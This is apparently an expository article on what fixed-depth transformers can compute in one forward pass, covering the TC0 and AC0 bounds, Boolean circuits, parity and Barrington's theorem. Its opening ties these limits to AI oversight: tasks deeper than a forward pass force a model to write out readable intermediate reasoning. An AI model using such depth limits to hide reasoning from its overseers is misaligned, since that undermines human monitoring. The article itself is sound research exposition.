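# What fixed-depth transformers cannot compute in one forward pass, and whether this limits the goals they can hold

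## What happens in one forward pass, and how circuits measure it

A transformer is a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017 and that now underlies nearly all large language models. It predicts what comes next in a text by passing the text through a stack of layers, and one trip through the stack is called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so a question of ten words and a document of a hundred thousand words go through the same stack.

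Computer scientists have used this fact to prove that a single forward pass cannot compute some functions, however the network was trained. Their tools come from circuit complexity, which studies how many logical gates a task needs and in how many successive levels. The results matter to people who work on AI safety because a model has to write out intermediate results as text, which people can read, when a task needs more successive steps than a forward pass offers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) bases a measure of depth on this argument. The limits also raise the question of which goals a model can hold, since a system that pursues a goal has to compute which outcomes count as reaching it.

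### From tokens to an output

The input is a sequence of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network looks up a vector of d numbers for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Without the position vectors, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be hard to tell apart. Each layer then replaces the resulting n vectors, one per position, with n new ones.

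*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines the two parts of a layer, attention and a feed-forward step. Attention moves information between positions. The network multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. A function called softmax turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that add up to one, where the weight on position j is exp(sⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(sₖ) over all k. Position i then receives the weighted average of the values. In models that generate text, a position draws only on itself and on earlier positions.

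Attention contributes counting and look-up to everything that follows. For example, an input might have four tokens, the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1, with each token's value equal to its bit. If the last position gives all four the same score, each weight is 1/4 and the average is 3/4, the fraction of ones, so one attention step has counted over the whole input. If instead the third token scores 5 and the others 0, the third gets about 98 percent of the weight, and the step has in effect looked up one bit.

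Several such attention computations, called heads, run side by side in each layer. The feed-forward step then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds constants, replaces negative entries with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The layer adds the output of each step, attention and feed-forward, to that step's input. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. Theorists usually simplify this output to a yes-or-no answer, so that the transformer decides whether an input string has some property.

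Three quantities describe a transformer's size. Depth is the number of layers, width covers the length d of the vectors and the number of heads, and precision is the number of bits that store each number. The input length n is not part of this size. Kolaitis and Sengupta compare a transformer to a finite automaton, a simple machine that has a fixed set of states but can read strings of any length.

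The model of a transformer has to limit numerical precision, because with unlimited precision a single number could hold the entire input. But if the number of bits is fixed, a head can no longer average over a long enough input. With equal scores, each weight for an input of length n is 1/n, which rounds down to zero once n is large enough. The usual compromise is the log-precision transformer, which stores each number in a number of bits proportional to log n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, point out that this is enough to store the address of any position but too little to pack a long input into one vector. Real hardware is more limited in this respect, since its number formats do not gain bits as the text gets longer.

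### Serial steps and input length

Within a layer, a graphics processor can compute the new vectors at all n positions at once. The new vector at position 700, for example, depends only on the previous layer's vectors at positions 1 to 700, which already exist. Only the layers have to be computed one after another. A recurrent network, the older design for processing text, carries a state from each token to the next, so a text of n tokens takes n successive updates. Transformers give up this long chain of updates in exchange for fast training on large amounts of text. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff, and they suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

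Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the successive steps in a network by breaking it down into elementary operations on one or two numbers and measuring the longest path from input to output. Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer contributes 2 steps (a multiplication, then setting negative results to zero). The second contributes 4, because each unit must also add four numbers after the multiplication, which takes two rounds of pairwise addition. The output contributes 3, for a total of 9. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the same method gives an upper bound of 11,322 + 20·log₂ T steps for an input of T tokens. At the model's maximum input length the bound is 11,662 steps, of which 340, about 3 percent, come from the length of the text.

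Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer in which every layer attends to the whole input:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. For vectors of length 4,096, the bracketed term is 65 for one token and 85 for a million tokens. Making the input a million times longer therefore increases the depth by less than a third, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. Depth has also grown slowly from one generation of models to the next. Sheffield and colleagues find no ordinary open-weight model above 17,000 steps on their measure. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the computation graphs of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's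 in depth.

The log₂ n in these formulas comes from adding n numbers in a tree, two at a time. Theorists often use gates that take any number of inputs. With these gates, the sum takes a constant number of levels, so the depth of a forward pass no longer depends on n.

The theory then lets n grow without bound while the network stays the same. It does this even though real transformers have finite context windows, because nearly every distinction between problems disappears once n has a ceiling. If no input is longer than 20 bits, a table with about two million entries can store a problem's answer for every input. Any problem can then be solved in one look-up, and none is harder than another in the relevant sense. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, add that the practical ceiling keeps rising, and that some of the theoretical predictions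 already show up at modest lengths. The drawback of letting n grow is that the theorems hold for large enough n and often don't specify how large. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer may easily solve a problem on short inputs even when their theorem rules out a solution that works for all lengths.

### Boolean circuits

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates that takes n bits and outputs one bit. Each gate applies a fixed rule to bits from the input or from earlier gates. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least k of its inputs are 1, for some fixed k, and a similar gate outputs 1 when at most k are. The standard threshold gate is the majority gate, which outputs 1 when more than half its inputs are 1.

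A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. All gates at the same level can work at the same time, so depth roughly corresponds to the time a parallel computer would need (London and Kanade, 2025, *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*). This makes circuits well suited to describing transformers.

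Limiting a circuit's depth restricts little unless its size is also limited, because any function of n bits has a circuit of about three levels. This circuit has NOT gates at the bottom where needed, one AND gate for each input string on which the answer is 1, and a single OR gate on top. It is the look-up table again, and it can need up to 2ⁿ gates. The theory therefore limits circuits to polynomial size, meaning at most nᵏ gates, up to a constant factor, for some fixed k.

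Each circuit handles inputs of one length. To cover all lengths, theorists use a circuit family, which has one circuit Cₙ for each length n, and they study how size and depth grow with n. The definition doesn't require the circuits for different lengths to be related, so the designer can build a separate answer into each one. This allows a family of trivial circuits to "solve" an undecidable problem. Suppose the input is a string of n ones and the question is whether the n-th computer program, in some numbering, ever halts. No algorithm answers this for all n, but for each n the answer is a single fixed bit, which Cₙ can simply output.

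Requiring the circuit family to be uniform closes the loophole. A family is uniform if one Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can write out Cₙ when given n, using only memory proportional to log n. Some results use a stricter condition. Uniform families are the fairer comparison for a trained transformer, which has one finite set of weights for inputs of every length.

### The parity of four bits

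Parity is the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The obvious method reads the n bits in order and flips a running answer at each 1, which takes n sequential steps, but a circuit of threshold gates can compute parity in two levels.

For four bits, the first level has four gates that all read the whole input. They compute [count≥1], [count≥2], [count≥3] and [count≥4], where each bracket is 1 if the statement holds and 0 if it does not. The second level combines them with alternating signs:

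[count≥1] − [count≥2] + [count≥3] − [count≥4]

On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the count is 3. The first three brackets are 1 and the last is 0, so the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the parity is odd. If the last bit were 0, the count would be 2 and the sum would be 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0. In general, when the count is c, the first c brackets are 1, and the alternating sum is 1 if c is odd and 0 if c is even.

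We can remove the minus signs by replacing [count≥2] with its opposite, [count≤1], and [count≥4] with [count≤3]. A final threshold gate then outputs 1 when at least three of the four first-level gates do. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the first-level gates output 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the final gate outputs 1. When the count is 2, only two of them output 1, so the final gate outputs 0. This circuit has five gates. For n bits, the same design needs n + 1 gates but still has depth 2, so the number of successive steps doesn't grow with the number of bits.

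### From AC0 to P

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources that suffice to solve them. Of the six classes relevant here, the first three consist of problems that polynomial-size circuit families can solve, and the other three concern ordinary sequential computers.

| Class | Resources | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers |
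| TC0 | The same, with majority gates added | Parity, sorting, multiplication |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n; gates with two inputs | Finding the value of a Boolean formula |
| L | Memory proportional to log n | Whether a path joins two points of a network |
| NL | The same memory, plus the ability to guess | The same, when all links are one-way |
| P | Time polynomial in n | Whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string |

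Memory proportional to log n is enough for a few counters and pointers into the input, but not for a copy of the input. "The ability to guess" means that the machine may branch at any step, and the answer is yes if at least one sequence of choices ends in yes. To look for a path through a one-way network, the machine repeatedly guesses the next link and stores only its current position.

With uniform circuits, each class contains the one before it:

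AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

TC0 is contained in NC1 because a tree of two-input gates with depth proportional to log n can compute the output of a majority gate. NC1 is contained in L because a machine can evaluate a circuit this shallow branch by branch, storing only its place on the current path.

The first inclusion in the chain, unlike the rest, is proven to be strict: AC0 is smaller than TC0. Parity is one problem that separates them. Consider a circuit with a layer of AND gates under one OR gate. If an AND gate outputs 1 without reading some bit, flipping that bit changes the parity, but the circuit still outputs 1, so it is wrong on one of the two inputs. Every AND gate must therefore read all n bits, which means it outputs 1 for exactly one string. The circuit needs one such gate for each string of odd parity, or 2ⁿ⁻¹ in total: 8 for four bits, and more than 10³⁰⁰ for a thousand.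 Adding layers reduces this number, but at any fixed depth it still grows faster than any polynomial in n. *Separating Circuits* (2021) proves Johan Håstad's theorem that a circuit of depth D for parity needs at least 2 to the power n^(1/(D−1))/10 gates. For a million bits at depth 3, that is at least 2¹⁰⁰ gates, compared with a million and one threshold gates.

Nobody has proved that any of the later inclusions is strict. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) notes this for the inclusions from TC0 through NC1 and L to P, and in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question. Most researchers believe that the classes differ. This matters for transformers because Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a log-precision transformer can decide only problems in TC0 in one forward pass. A claim that such a transformer cannot solve some problem in NC1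 in one pass therefore holds only if TC0 and NC1 differ.

### Reductions and complete problems

Reductions remove most of the guesswork about which problems of a larger class fall outside TC0, which makes conditional limits easier to use. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an easily computed translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Anyone who can solve B can therefore solve A by translating first.

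For example, parity reduces to tracking two cups. Each bit in a string becomes an instruction, where 1 means swap the cups and 0 means leave them alone. The cups end up in each other's places exactly when the number of ones is odd. This translation handles each bit separately, with almost no computation. If AC0 circuits could track the cups, they could therefore also solve parity, which they cannot.

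A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class. The reduction has to be weaker than the classes being compared, or it could solve the original problem itself. In the table above, the examples for NC1, L, NL and P are all complete for their classes.

Suppose a transformer could solve a P-complete problem X in one forward pass, for inputs of every length. Then X would be in TC0. Since every problem in P reduces to X, all of P would be in TC0 too, and every class from TC0 to P would be the same. So if P is larger than TC0, no such transformer exists. Merrill and Sabharwal use completeness this way to derive a list of specific tasks from their single theorem.

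### Expressivity and learnability

All of this concerns expressivity, which is whether some setting of a network's weights computes a given function. Learnability is whether training finds such a setting. An expressivity limit applies to every possible setting of the weights, so more data, longer training or a better training method cannot overcome it.

If a function lies outside TC0, a log-precision transformer with fixed weights must make mistakes at infinitely many input lengths. (If it made mistakes at only finitely many lengths, a circuit family could correct them with a stored list of answers, which would put the function in TC0.) But the theorem guarantees only at least one wrong answer at each of those lengths. It does not by itself rule out a transformer that is right on most inputs, or on all inputs short enough to occur in practice.

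Even when some setting of a transformer's weights computes a function, training may not find it. Parity is in TC0, and Strobl and colleagues list a transformer that David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed by hand to recognize it. But Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, could not get transformers to learn it. Their network had four layers and vectors of length 256. Trained on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings, it got between 49.7 and 59.1 percent of those examples right across five runs, where guessing would give about 50. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so a short lookup table could give the parity of every one. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure to optimization, and they favor an explanation by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin. Flipping any single bit of the input flips the parity, and for functions this sensitive, the good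 weight settings are isolated, sharp points that training easily misses.

Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do on 19 tasks and found that predictions of failure were much more reliable than predictions of success. But a theory can correctly predict failure for the wrong reason. Several of the theories get the outcome right on parity because they class it as inexpressible, but the network could not fit 256 strings, which suggests a problem with training instead. A failed training run is therefore weak evidence for an expressivity limit, because establishing one requires a proof that covers all settings of the weights.

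## Proofs that a fixed-depth transformer is a constant-depth threshold circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem covers every setting of the weights because it relies on how few bits each step of a transformer handles. In a log-precision transformer, nearly every operation takes in and puts out a number of bits proportional to log n, and a small circuit can compute any function of so few bits by table look-up. The one exception is the sum over all positions in attention, and threshold gates can add n numbers in a constant number of levels. From these two facts Merrill and Sabharwal built, for any log-precision transformer with d layers, a family of polynomial-size threshold circuits with the same output on every input. The depth of the circuits is

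3 + (9 + 2d⊕)·d

Here d is the number of layers (no longer the length of the vectors), and d⊕ is the depth of a threshold circuit that adds n numbers. Neither depends on n, so the transformer can decide only problems in TC0.

### The proof, one layer at a time

The proof uses a simplified description of a transformer. Each position i holds a vector hᵢ that takes up at most c·log₂ n bits in total, for some constant c. An attention head has a similarity function s that assigns a positive number to each pair of vectors. In a standard transformer this is the exponential of the score. The head's output at position i is

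aᵢ = Σⱼ (s(hᵢ, hⱼ) / Zᵢ) · hⱼ, where Zᵢ = Σⱼ s(hᵢ, hⱼ)

A function f then combines the outputs of the heads with the old vector hᵢ. This function represents the rest of the layer, including the value matrices and the feed-forward step. The construction relies only on how many bits s and f take in and put out, so the result holds for any activation function and any way of scoring pairs of positions.

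A look-up circuit for a function of m bits needs up to 2ᵐ AND gates, which is far too many when m is n, the length of the whole text. But when m is c·log₂ n, 2ᵐ equals nᶜ, which is polynomial in n. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) first observed this in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, for a simpler kind of attention. Merrill and Sabharwal extended it to functions with several output bits. The output bits share the AND gates and each has its own OR gate, so the circuit still has three levels.

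The simulation begins with a table that turns each token and its position into the starting vector. This accounts for the 3 at the front of the formula. Each layer then takes five steps, and the circuit carries out each step for all positions at once.

| Step | Method | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity s(hᵢ, hⱼ) for every pair | Table | 3 |
| Total similarity Zᵢ | Addition of n numbers | d⊕ |
| Each vector hⱼ times its weight s(hᵢ, hⱼ) / Zᵢ | Table | 3 |
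| Sum of the weighted vectors | Addition of n numbers | d⊕ |
| New vector from f | Table | 3 |

The levels add up to 9 + 2d⊕. The third step includes a division and a multiplication. AC0 circuits cannot multiply two n-bit numbers, but they can multiply these because each has only c·log₂ n bits, so a table can list every possible product.

The two additions are harder, because each combines n numbers and a table for all of them would be exponentially large. The numbers are in floating-point form, m·2ᵉ, with p/2 bits each for m and the exponent e. The circuit first multiplies them all by a power of two large enough to make every one an integer. It then adds the integers exactly and converts the total back to floating point, dropping the low-order bits that don't fit. For example, doubling 1, 12 and 1/2 gives 2, 24 and 1, which add up to 27, or 11011 in binary. If there is room for only three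 significant bits, the circuit keeps 110 followed by two zeros, which is 24, and halving this gives 12 instead of 13.5. With p/2 bits for m, the relative error is at most 4/2^(p/2).

Threshold gates add the integers column by column. For 1,000 integers, each binary column contains at most 1,000 ones, so the count fits in 10 bits. Threshold gates that read the whole column can find this count in a constant number of levels, much as they did for parity. Shifting each count to its column's place value and grouping the first bits of all the counts into one integer, the second bits into another, and so on, gives 10 integers with the same sum as the original 1,000. The standard construction reduces these 10 to two, again in constant depth, and AC0 circuits can add two numbers.

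Stacking d layers multiplies the circuit depth of one layer by d. A two-layer transformer becomes a circuit of depth 21 + 4d⊕, and a hundred-layer transformer becomes one of depth 903 + 200d⊕. A longer input adds gates but does not increase the depth.

The number of gates is polynomial but enormous. For 1,024 tokens and vectors of only 20 bits, the similarity table for each pair of positions has 2⁴⁰ AND gates, about a trillion, and there are about a million pairs. The circuit helps place transformers among the complexity classes, but it doesn't show how a trained model works or how it could run more efficiently.

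So far, the argument shows only that a suitable circuit exists for each n. To prove that the family is uniform, Merrill and Sabharwal describe a machine that prints the circuit using memory proportional to log n. The machine uses a counter to step through the rows of each table, computing each entry as it goes. This requires the extra assumption that s, f and the embedding are computable in memory proportional to the size of their inputs. Ordinary attention and feed-forward steps on log-precision numbers meet this assumption. The machine also pads the sub-circuits with unused gates to standard sizes, so that it can calculate where each wire goes without storing what it has printed.

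### From hard attention to saturated attention

Hao, Angluin and Frank proved that transformers with unique hard attention, in which each head copies the value from the single highest-scoring position, can decide only problems in AC0. The result holds for numbers of any precision. After one layer with one head, the vector at a position depends on at most two tokens and their positions, and each further layer at most doubles this number. With a fixed number of layers and heads, each vector therefore depends on a fixed number of tokens. These tokens and their positions can be specified with a number of bits proportional to log n, so tables suffice again. An AND gate can then check whether a position outscores all the others. The circuit doesn't need majority gates because the heads never add up values from different positions.

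Unique hard attention is a poor model of real transformers because a transformer that uses it cannot determine whether most of the bits in a long input are ones. This problem, called majority, is not in AC0, but a softmax head can solve it by averaging. The AC0 bound is also loose, since Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that transformers with unique hard attention cannot solve some AC0 problems.

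In *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) studied saturated attention, a compromise between hard and softmax attention. Saturated attention, also called average-hard attention, divides the weight equally among all positions that tie for the highest score. When all scores are equal, it averages over the whole input, as softmax does. They proved that saturated transformers can compute functions that hard-attention transformers cannot, and that with floating-point numbers they can compute only functions in TC0.

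Their circuit families were not uniform. Strobl (2023), in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*, showed that uniform circuits suffice for log-precision numbers. Her circuit finds the highest score and marks every position that has it. It then replaces the vectors at unmarked positions with zeros, adds up all the vectors, and divides by the number of marked positions. The softmax theorem does not directly cover saturated attention, because its proof uses a similarity between two positions that depends only on their own vectors. In saturated attention, a position's weight also depends on whether any other position scores higher.

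### Transformers as sentences of logic

The bound has an equivalent form in logic. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that for any log-precision transformer, there is a single sentence of first-order logic with majority quantifiers that is true of exactly the inputs the transformer accepts. Its variables stand for positions in the input. The sentence can refer to the token at a position, compare positions, and use the binary digits of a position's number. Besides "for all i" and "there is an i", it can contain the quantifier M i, which means "for at least half of all positions i".

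For example, the following sentence describes strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

M i. a(i) ∧ M j. b(j) ∧ ¬∃k,ℓ. (a(k) ∧ b(ℓ) ∧ ℓ < k)

It requires that at least half the tokens are a's, at least half are b's, and no b comes before an a. It is true of aaaabbbb but false of aaabbbbb, which has too few a's, and of baaaabbb, which has a b before the a's.

The translation works because earlier research had matched logics with circuit classes. First-order logic without the majority quantifier corresponds to AC0, and adding the quantifier gives TC0, just as adding majority gates does. Both matches use log-time uniformity, which is strict because a machine has only time proportional to log n, barely enough to read the gate numbers, to tell what type gate i is and whether it feeds into gate j.

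To meet this condition, Merrill and Sabharwal used the fact that a transformer applies the same operations at every position. They padded the circuit for each operation to the same size, a power of two. A machine can then find which operation a gate belongs to by dropping the last few binary digits of the gate's number.

This version of the theorem implies that one integer division can replace the whole forward pass, because integer division is complete for log-time-uniform TC0. For any log-precision transformer and any input, there are two integers, definable from the input in first-order logic, such that one particular bit of their quotient is the transformer's answer. The stricter condition also leads to a limit that does not depend on any conjecture. Eric Allender had proved that the permanent, a function of a matrix similar to the determinant, is not in log-time-uniform TC0, so a log-precision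 transformer cannot compute it.

Every log-precision transformer has a matching sentence, but Merrill and Sabharwal believe many sentences have no matching transformer.

### More than logarithmic precision

The original proof depends on logarithmic precision in two places. If the precision p is n bits instead of a multiple of log n, a table for a function of p bits has 2ⁿ rows. The conversion to integers also fails, because exponents of n/2 bits can produce integers with around 2^(n/2) digits. This raised the possibility that transformers with more precise numbers could compute functions outside TC0.

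Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, showed that softmax transformers stay in log-time-uniform TC0 with any polynomial number of bits of precision, such as n³. He replaced the tables with circuits for arithmetic. Log-time-uniform TC0 circuits can multiply and divide integers with polynomially many bits, multiply n such integers together, and approximate exponentials and square roots by adding the first terms of a power series.

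To add numbers with very different exponents, Chiang's circuit sorts them into blocks with similar exponents and adds the numbers within each block exactly. The blocks differ so much in magnitude that the largest block total determines the answer unless it falls exactly halfway between two representable numbers. In that case, the sign of the second-largest total decides which way to round.

For saturated attention, Chiang needed no rounding if the weights are fractions and there is no layer normalization, a common rescaling step that involves square roots. Every intermediate result is then a fraction too. Averaging n fractions over a common denominator can produce a fraction about n times as long, so if the position vectors have p-bit entries, the fractions after L layers can have around p·nᴸ bits. For a fixed L, this is polynomial in n, but it is impractical. With 10-bit entries, 100 tokens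 and three layers, it is on the order of ten million bits.

Exact softmax produces irrational numbers, which no finite number of bits can represent exactly. Chiang bounded the error in the final output by showing that TC0 circuits can compute it to within 2 to the power −q(n), for any polynomial q. An exact softmax transformer is therefore in TC0 as long as its output always stays at least that far from the boundary between yes and no. This leaves out only transformers that rely on smaller margins. For 1,000 tokens, even a margin of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, far smaller than the rounding errors of an ordinary computation.

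### Constant precision

Real models store numbers in 8, 16 or 32 bits, however long the input. The limits on log-precision transformers still apply to them, because reducing the precision makes a transformer weaker. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a constant number of bits per number can decide only problems in AC0, even if its width grows polynomially with n.

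Their proof treats a running total that is rounded after every addition as a finite automaton, whose states are the representable numbers. Rounded addition preserves order, meaning that if one total is at least as large as another, it still is after adding the same number to both. Adding the same number repeatedly therefore moves the total in one direction until it stops changing, so it can never cycle. The same is true of the total after each repetition of any sequence of numbers. AC0 circuits can simulate any automaton without such cycles. An automaton for parity does have a cycle, because it has to alternate between two states at each 1.

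*Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the total getting stuck. With three significant bits, 9 is not representable and rounds to 8, so a total that grows by 1 at a time stops at 8. The paper also works out exactly what constant-precision transformers can recognize if they use the original transformer design, which reads the input with one stack of layers and writes the output with another, but without position vectors. These models can count each type of token only up to a fixed limit. They can check whether an input contains exactly five a's, for example, but not whether it contains more a's than b's.

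Li and colleagues also objected that the earlier TC0 proofs assume that a transformer adds all the numbers exactly and rounds once at the end. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In the three-bit format, (1 + 4) + 5 gives 10, but 1 + (4 + 5) gives 8. Li and colleagues proved that the TC0 bound still holds with this kind of rounding for log-precision fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent, but left open whether it holds for log-precision floating-point numbers. This gap affects only the idealized model, because their AC0 theorem covers constant-precision floating-point numbers, which are what real formats use.

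The AC0 bound is tighter than the TC0 bound, but it may be of little use for inputs of ordinary length. Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how long an input can be before an equal attention weight of 1/n on each of its n tokens rounds to zero. By their formulas, the limit is about 2,000 tokens for an 8-bit format and about 67 million for the standard 16-bit format. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a larger range of exponents, it is 2¹³⁴, or about 10⁴⁰. Running totals can get stuck sooner. For example, a 32-bit floating-point total that grows by 1 at a time stops at 2²⁴, about 17 million. Even so, a head in a real model can average over a typical input. The log-precision model allows this, and the AC0 theorem rules it out only for much longer inputs. TC0 is therefore the better guide to what models can do at the lengths people use, although constant precision puts them in AC0 as input length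 goes to infinity.

The results so far fit together as follows.

| Attention | Precision | Class | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any | AC0 | Hao, Angluin and Frank |
| Saturated | Proportional to log n | Non-uniform TC0 | Merrill and colleagues |
| Saturated | Proportional to log n | Uniform TC0 | Strobl |
| Saturated, fractional weights, no layer normalization | Exact | Uniform TC0 | Chiang |
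| Softmax | Constant | AC0 | Li and colleagues |
| Softmax | Proportional to log n | Uniform TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Softmax | Polynomial in n | Uniform TC0 | Chiang |

### What width and data cannot change

The theorem holds for all weights, so it holds for any training data. The original theorem also covers every individual model, however wide, because a single network's width stays fixed as the input length n grows. But it doesn't cover a series of networks that get wider as the input gets longer, because it limits each vector to c·log₂ n bits in total. Its table for f also has n to the power (k + 1)c rows for k heads, which is polynomial in n only if k is fixed.

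Later proofs do cover growing width, because they use arithmetic circuits whose size is polynomial in the width. Li and colleagues proved the TC0 bound for log-precision fixed-point transformers of any polynomial width. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, extended it to width and precision that both grow polynomially. So even if each input length n has its own network, with vectors of n¹⁰ entries, the computation stays in TC0. The networks in Li and colleagues' theorem can be unrelated to one another, so the bound is non-uniform TC0. Svete and colleagues require that a machine with memory proportional to log n can generate the weights for each length, so their bound is uniform TC0. Within these bounds, extra width can still help a transformer solve more problems or handle longer inputs.

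The proofs would fail if width could grow faster than any polynomial. Attention could then gather all n input bits into one vector, and a feed-forward step with 2ⁿ units could look up the answer to any yes-or-no question about them. The proofs would also fail with unbounded precision, because Chiang's results cover exact softmax only when the output stays at least some minimum distance from the decision boundary.

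The number of layers has to stay fixed as well. With log₂ n layers, the formula gives a depth of 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)·log₂ n, which grows with n, so the circuits no longer meet the definition of TC0. The theorem also applies only to a single forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal note that it doesn't cover a model that generates tokens and then reads them as input.

### Which design choices matter

Theorists have used many versions of the transformer, and it was unclear which differences mattered. Svete and colleagues compared these versions with blank padding tokens added to the input, which makes the match with circuit classes exact. They found that depth matters, as does precision up to a multiple of log n, but width and the choice between softmax and saturated attention do not.

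These findings assume that each position has enough bits in total to tell n positions apart, which is proportional to log n. With a fixed number of layers, constant precision then gives exactly AC0, and precision that grows at least as fast as log n gives exactly TC0. The arrangement of the bits also matters. Vectors with a constant number of log-precision entries are enough for all of TC0, but vectors with polynomially many constant-precision entries are not, because such a transformer cannot count without limit. Only the numbers computed during the forward pass need the extra precision, so a model can store its weights in a few bits each, as many compressed models do, and still compute everything in TC0.

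The upper bounds also hold without padding tokens, but Svete and colleagues conjecture that ordinary transformers of realistic size can't solve every problem in TC0. Attention compares pairs of positions, so its computation grows as n², while a TC0 circuit may have n³ or n¹⁰ gates.

An ordinary transformer can nevertheless evaluate such a circuit if the input describes it. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer with 2d layers that takes a description of any threshold circuit of depth d, followed by the circuit's input bits, and computes the result. For each level of the circuit, one layer retrieves the value of the gate that each wire comes from. The next layer averages the values on each gate's wires and compares the average with the gate's threshold. The transformer has enough room for this because the description lists every gate, so the input includes at least one position per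 gate.

The effect of some architectural details still depends on how the theory models them. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that layer normalization can drastically change what a transformer can compute, depending on its definition. Chiang's proofs for softmax, for instance, require layer normalization to include the usual small positive constant that prevents division by zero. In the constant-precision models that Ahvonen and colleagues studied, neither adding layer normalization nor changing the number of heads affects what the transformer can compute.

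## Functions out of reach if standard complexity conjectures hold

A log-precision transformer cannot solve a problem complete for NC1, L, NL or P in one forward pass unless that class is contained in TC0. The classes are nested, so if TC0 differs from NC1, it also differs from L, NL and P. But P could be larger than TC0 even if NC1 were not, so a limit on a P-complete problem rests on a weaker assumption than a limit on an NC1-complete one. The limits on NC1-complete problems are more surprising, because some of these problems look very easy, such as keeping track of five objects.

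### The S5 word problem

S5 is the set of all 120 rearrangements, or permutations, of five objects. In the S5 word problem, the input is a sequence of these permutations, and the task is to find their combined effect. For example, the objects A, B, C, D and E might start in places 1 to 5, and the input might be three instructions: swap places 1 and 2, swap places 2 and 3, and move the last object to the front.

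ABCDE → BACDE → BCADE → EBCAD

With two cups, it was enough to count how often each instruction occurs, but here their order also matters. If the first two instructions change places, the objects end up as ECABD.

A finite automaton with 120 states, one per arrangement, solves the problem by reading the instructions one at a time. A parallel machine can be faster by combining neighboring instructions in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions. Each combination is a look-up in a fixed table of 120 × 120 entries, so circuits of logarithmic depth can do this, and the problem is in NC1. No one knows whether majority gates can reduce the number of rounds to a constant.

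### Barrington's theorem

David Barrington proved in 1986 that the S5 word problem is complete for NC1. His proof turns any circuit of depth d with two-input gates into a sequence of at most 4ᵈ instructions for rearranging five objects. Each instruction reads one input bit and applies one of two permutations, depending on the bit. The objects all end up where they started if the circuit outputs 0, and all end up in different positions, in a pattern known in advance, if it outputs 1.

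The main step is to build an AND gate out of permutations. Let α move every object one place to the right and the last object to the front. Let β move the objects in places 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to places 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. Four instructions then compute the AND of two bits x and y:

| Instruction | Arrangement if x and y are both 1 |
|---|---|
| Start | ABCDE |
| If x is 1, apply α | EABCD |
| If y is 1, apply β | ACEDB |
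| If x is 1, undo α | CEDBA |
| If y is 1, undo β | DCAEB |

If x is 0, only the instructions β and its reversal remain, and they cancel. If y is 0, α and its reversal cancel. So the objects move only if both bits are 1.

The construction can be repeated because the combined permutation, from ABCDE to DCAEB, moves the objects through all five places in a single cycle, as α and β do. After the places are renamed, it can serve as α or β in the next gate. A NOT gate adds a fixed permutation at the end that undoes the cycle, so the objects move when the answer was 0 and stay when it was 1. This permutation can be merged into the last instruction, so it adds no length. OR gates can be built from AND and NOT gates.

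Each level of gates uses two shorter sequences twice each, which multiplies the length by four, so a circuit of depth 10 becomes about a million instructions. A circuit of depth c·log₂ n becomes 4^(c·log₂ n) = n²ᶜ instructions, which is polynomial in n. The translation takes almost no computation, since each instruction depends on a single input bit. A constant-depth threshold circuit for the S5 word problem would therefore give one for every problem in NC1.

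### Why four objects are easier than five

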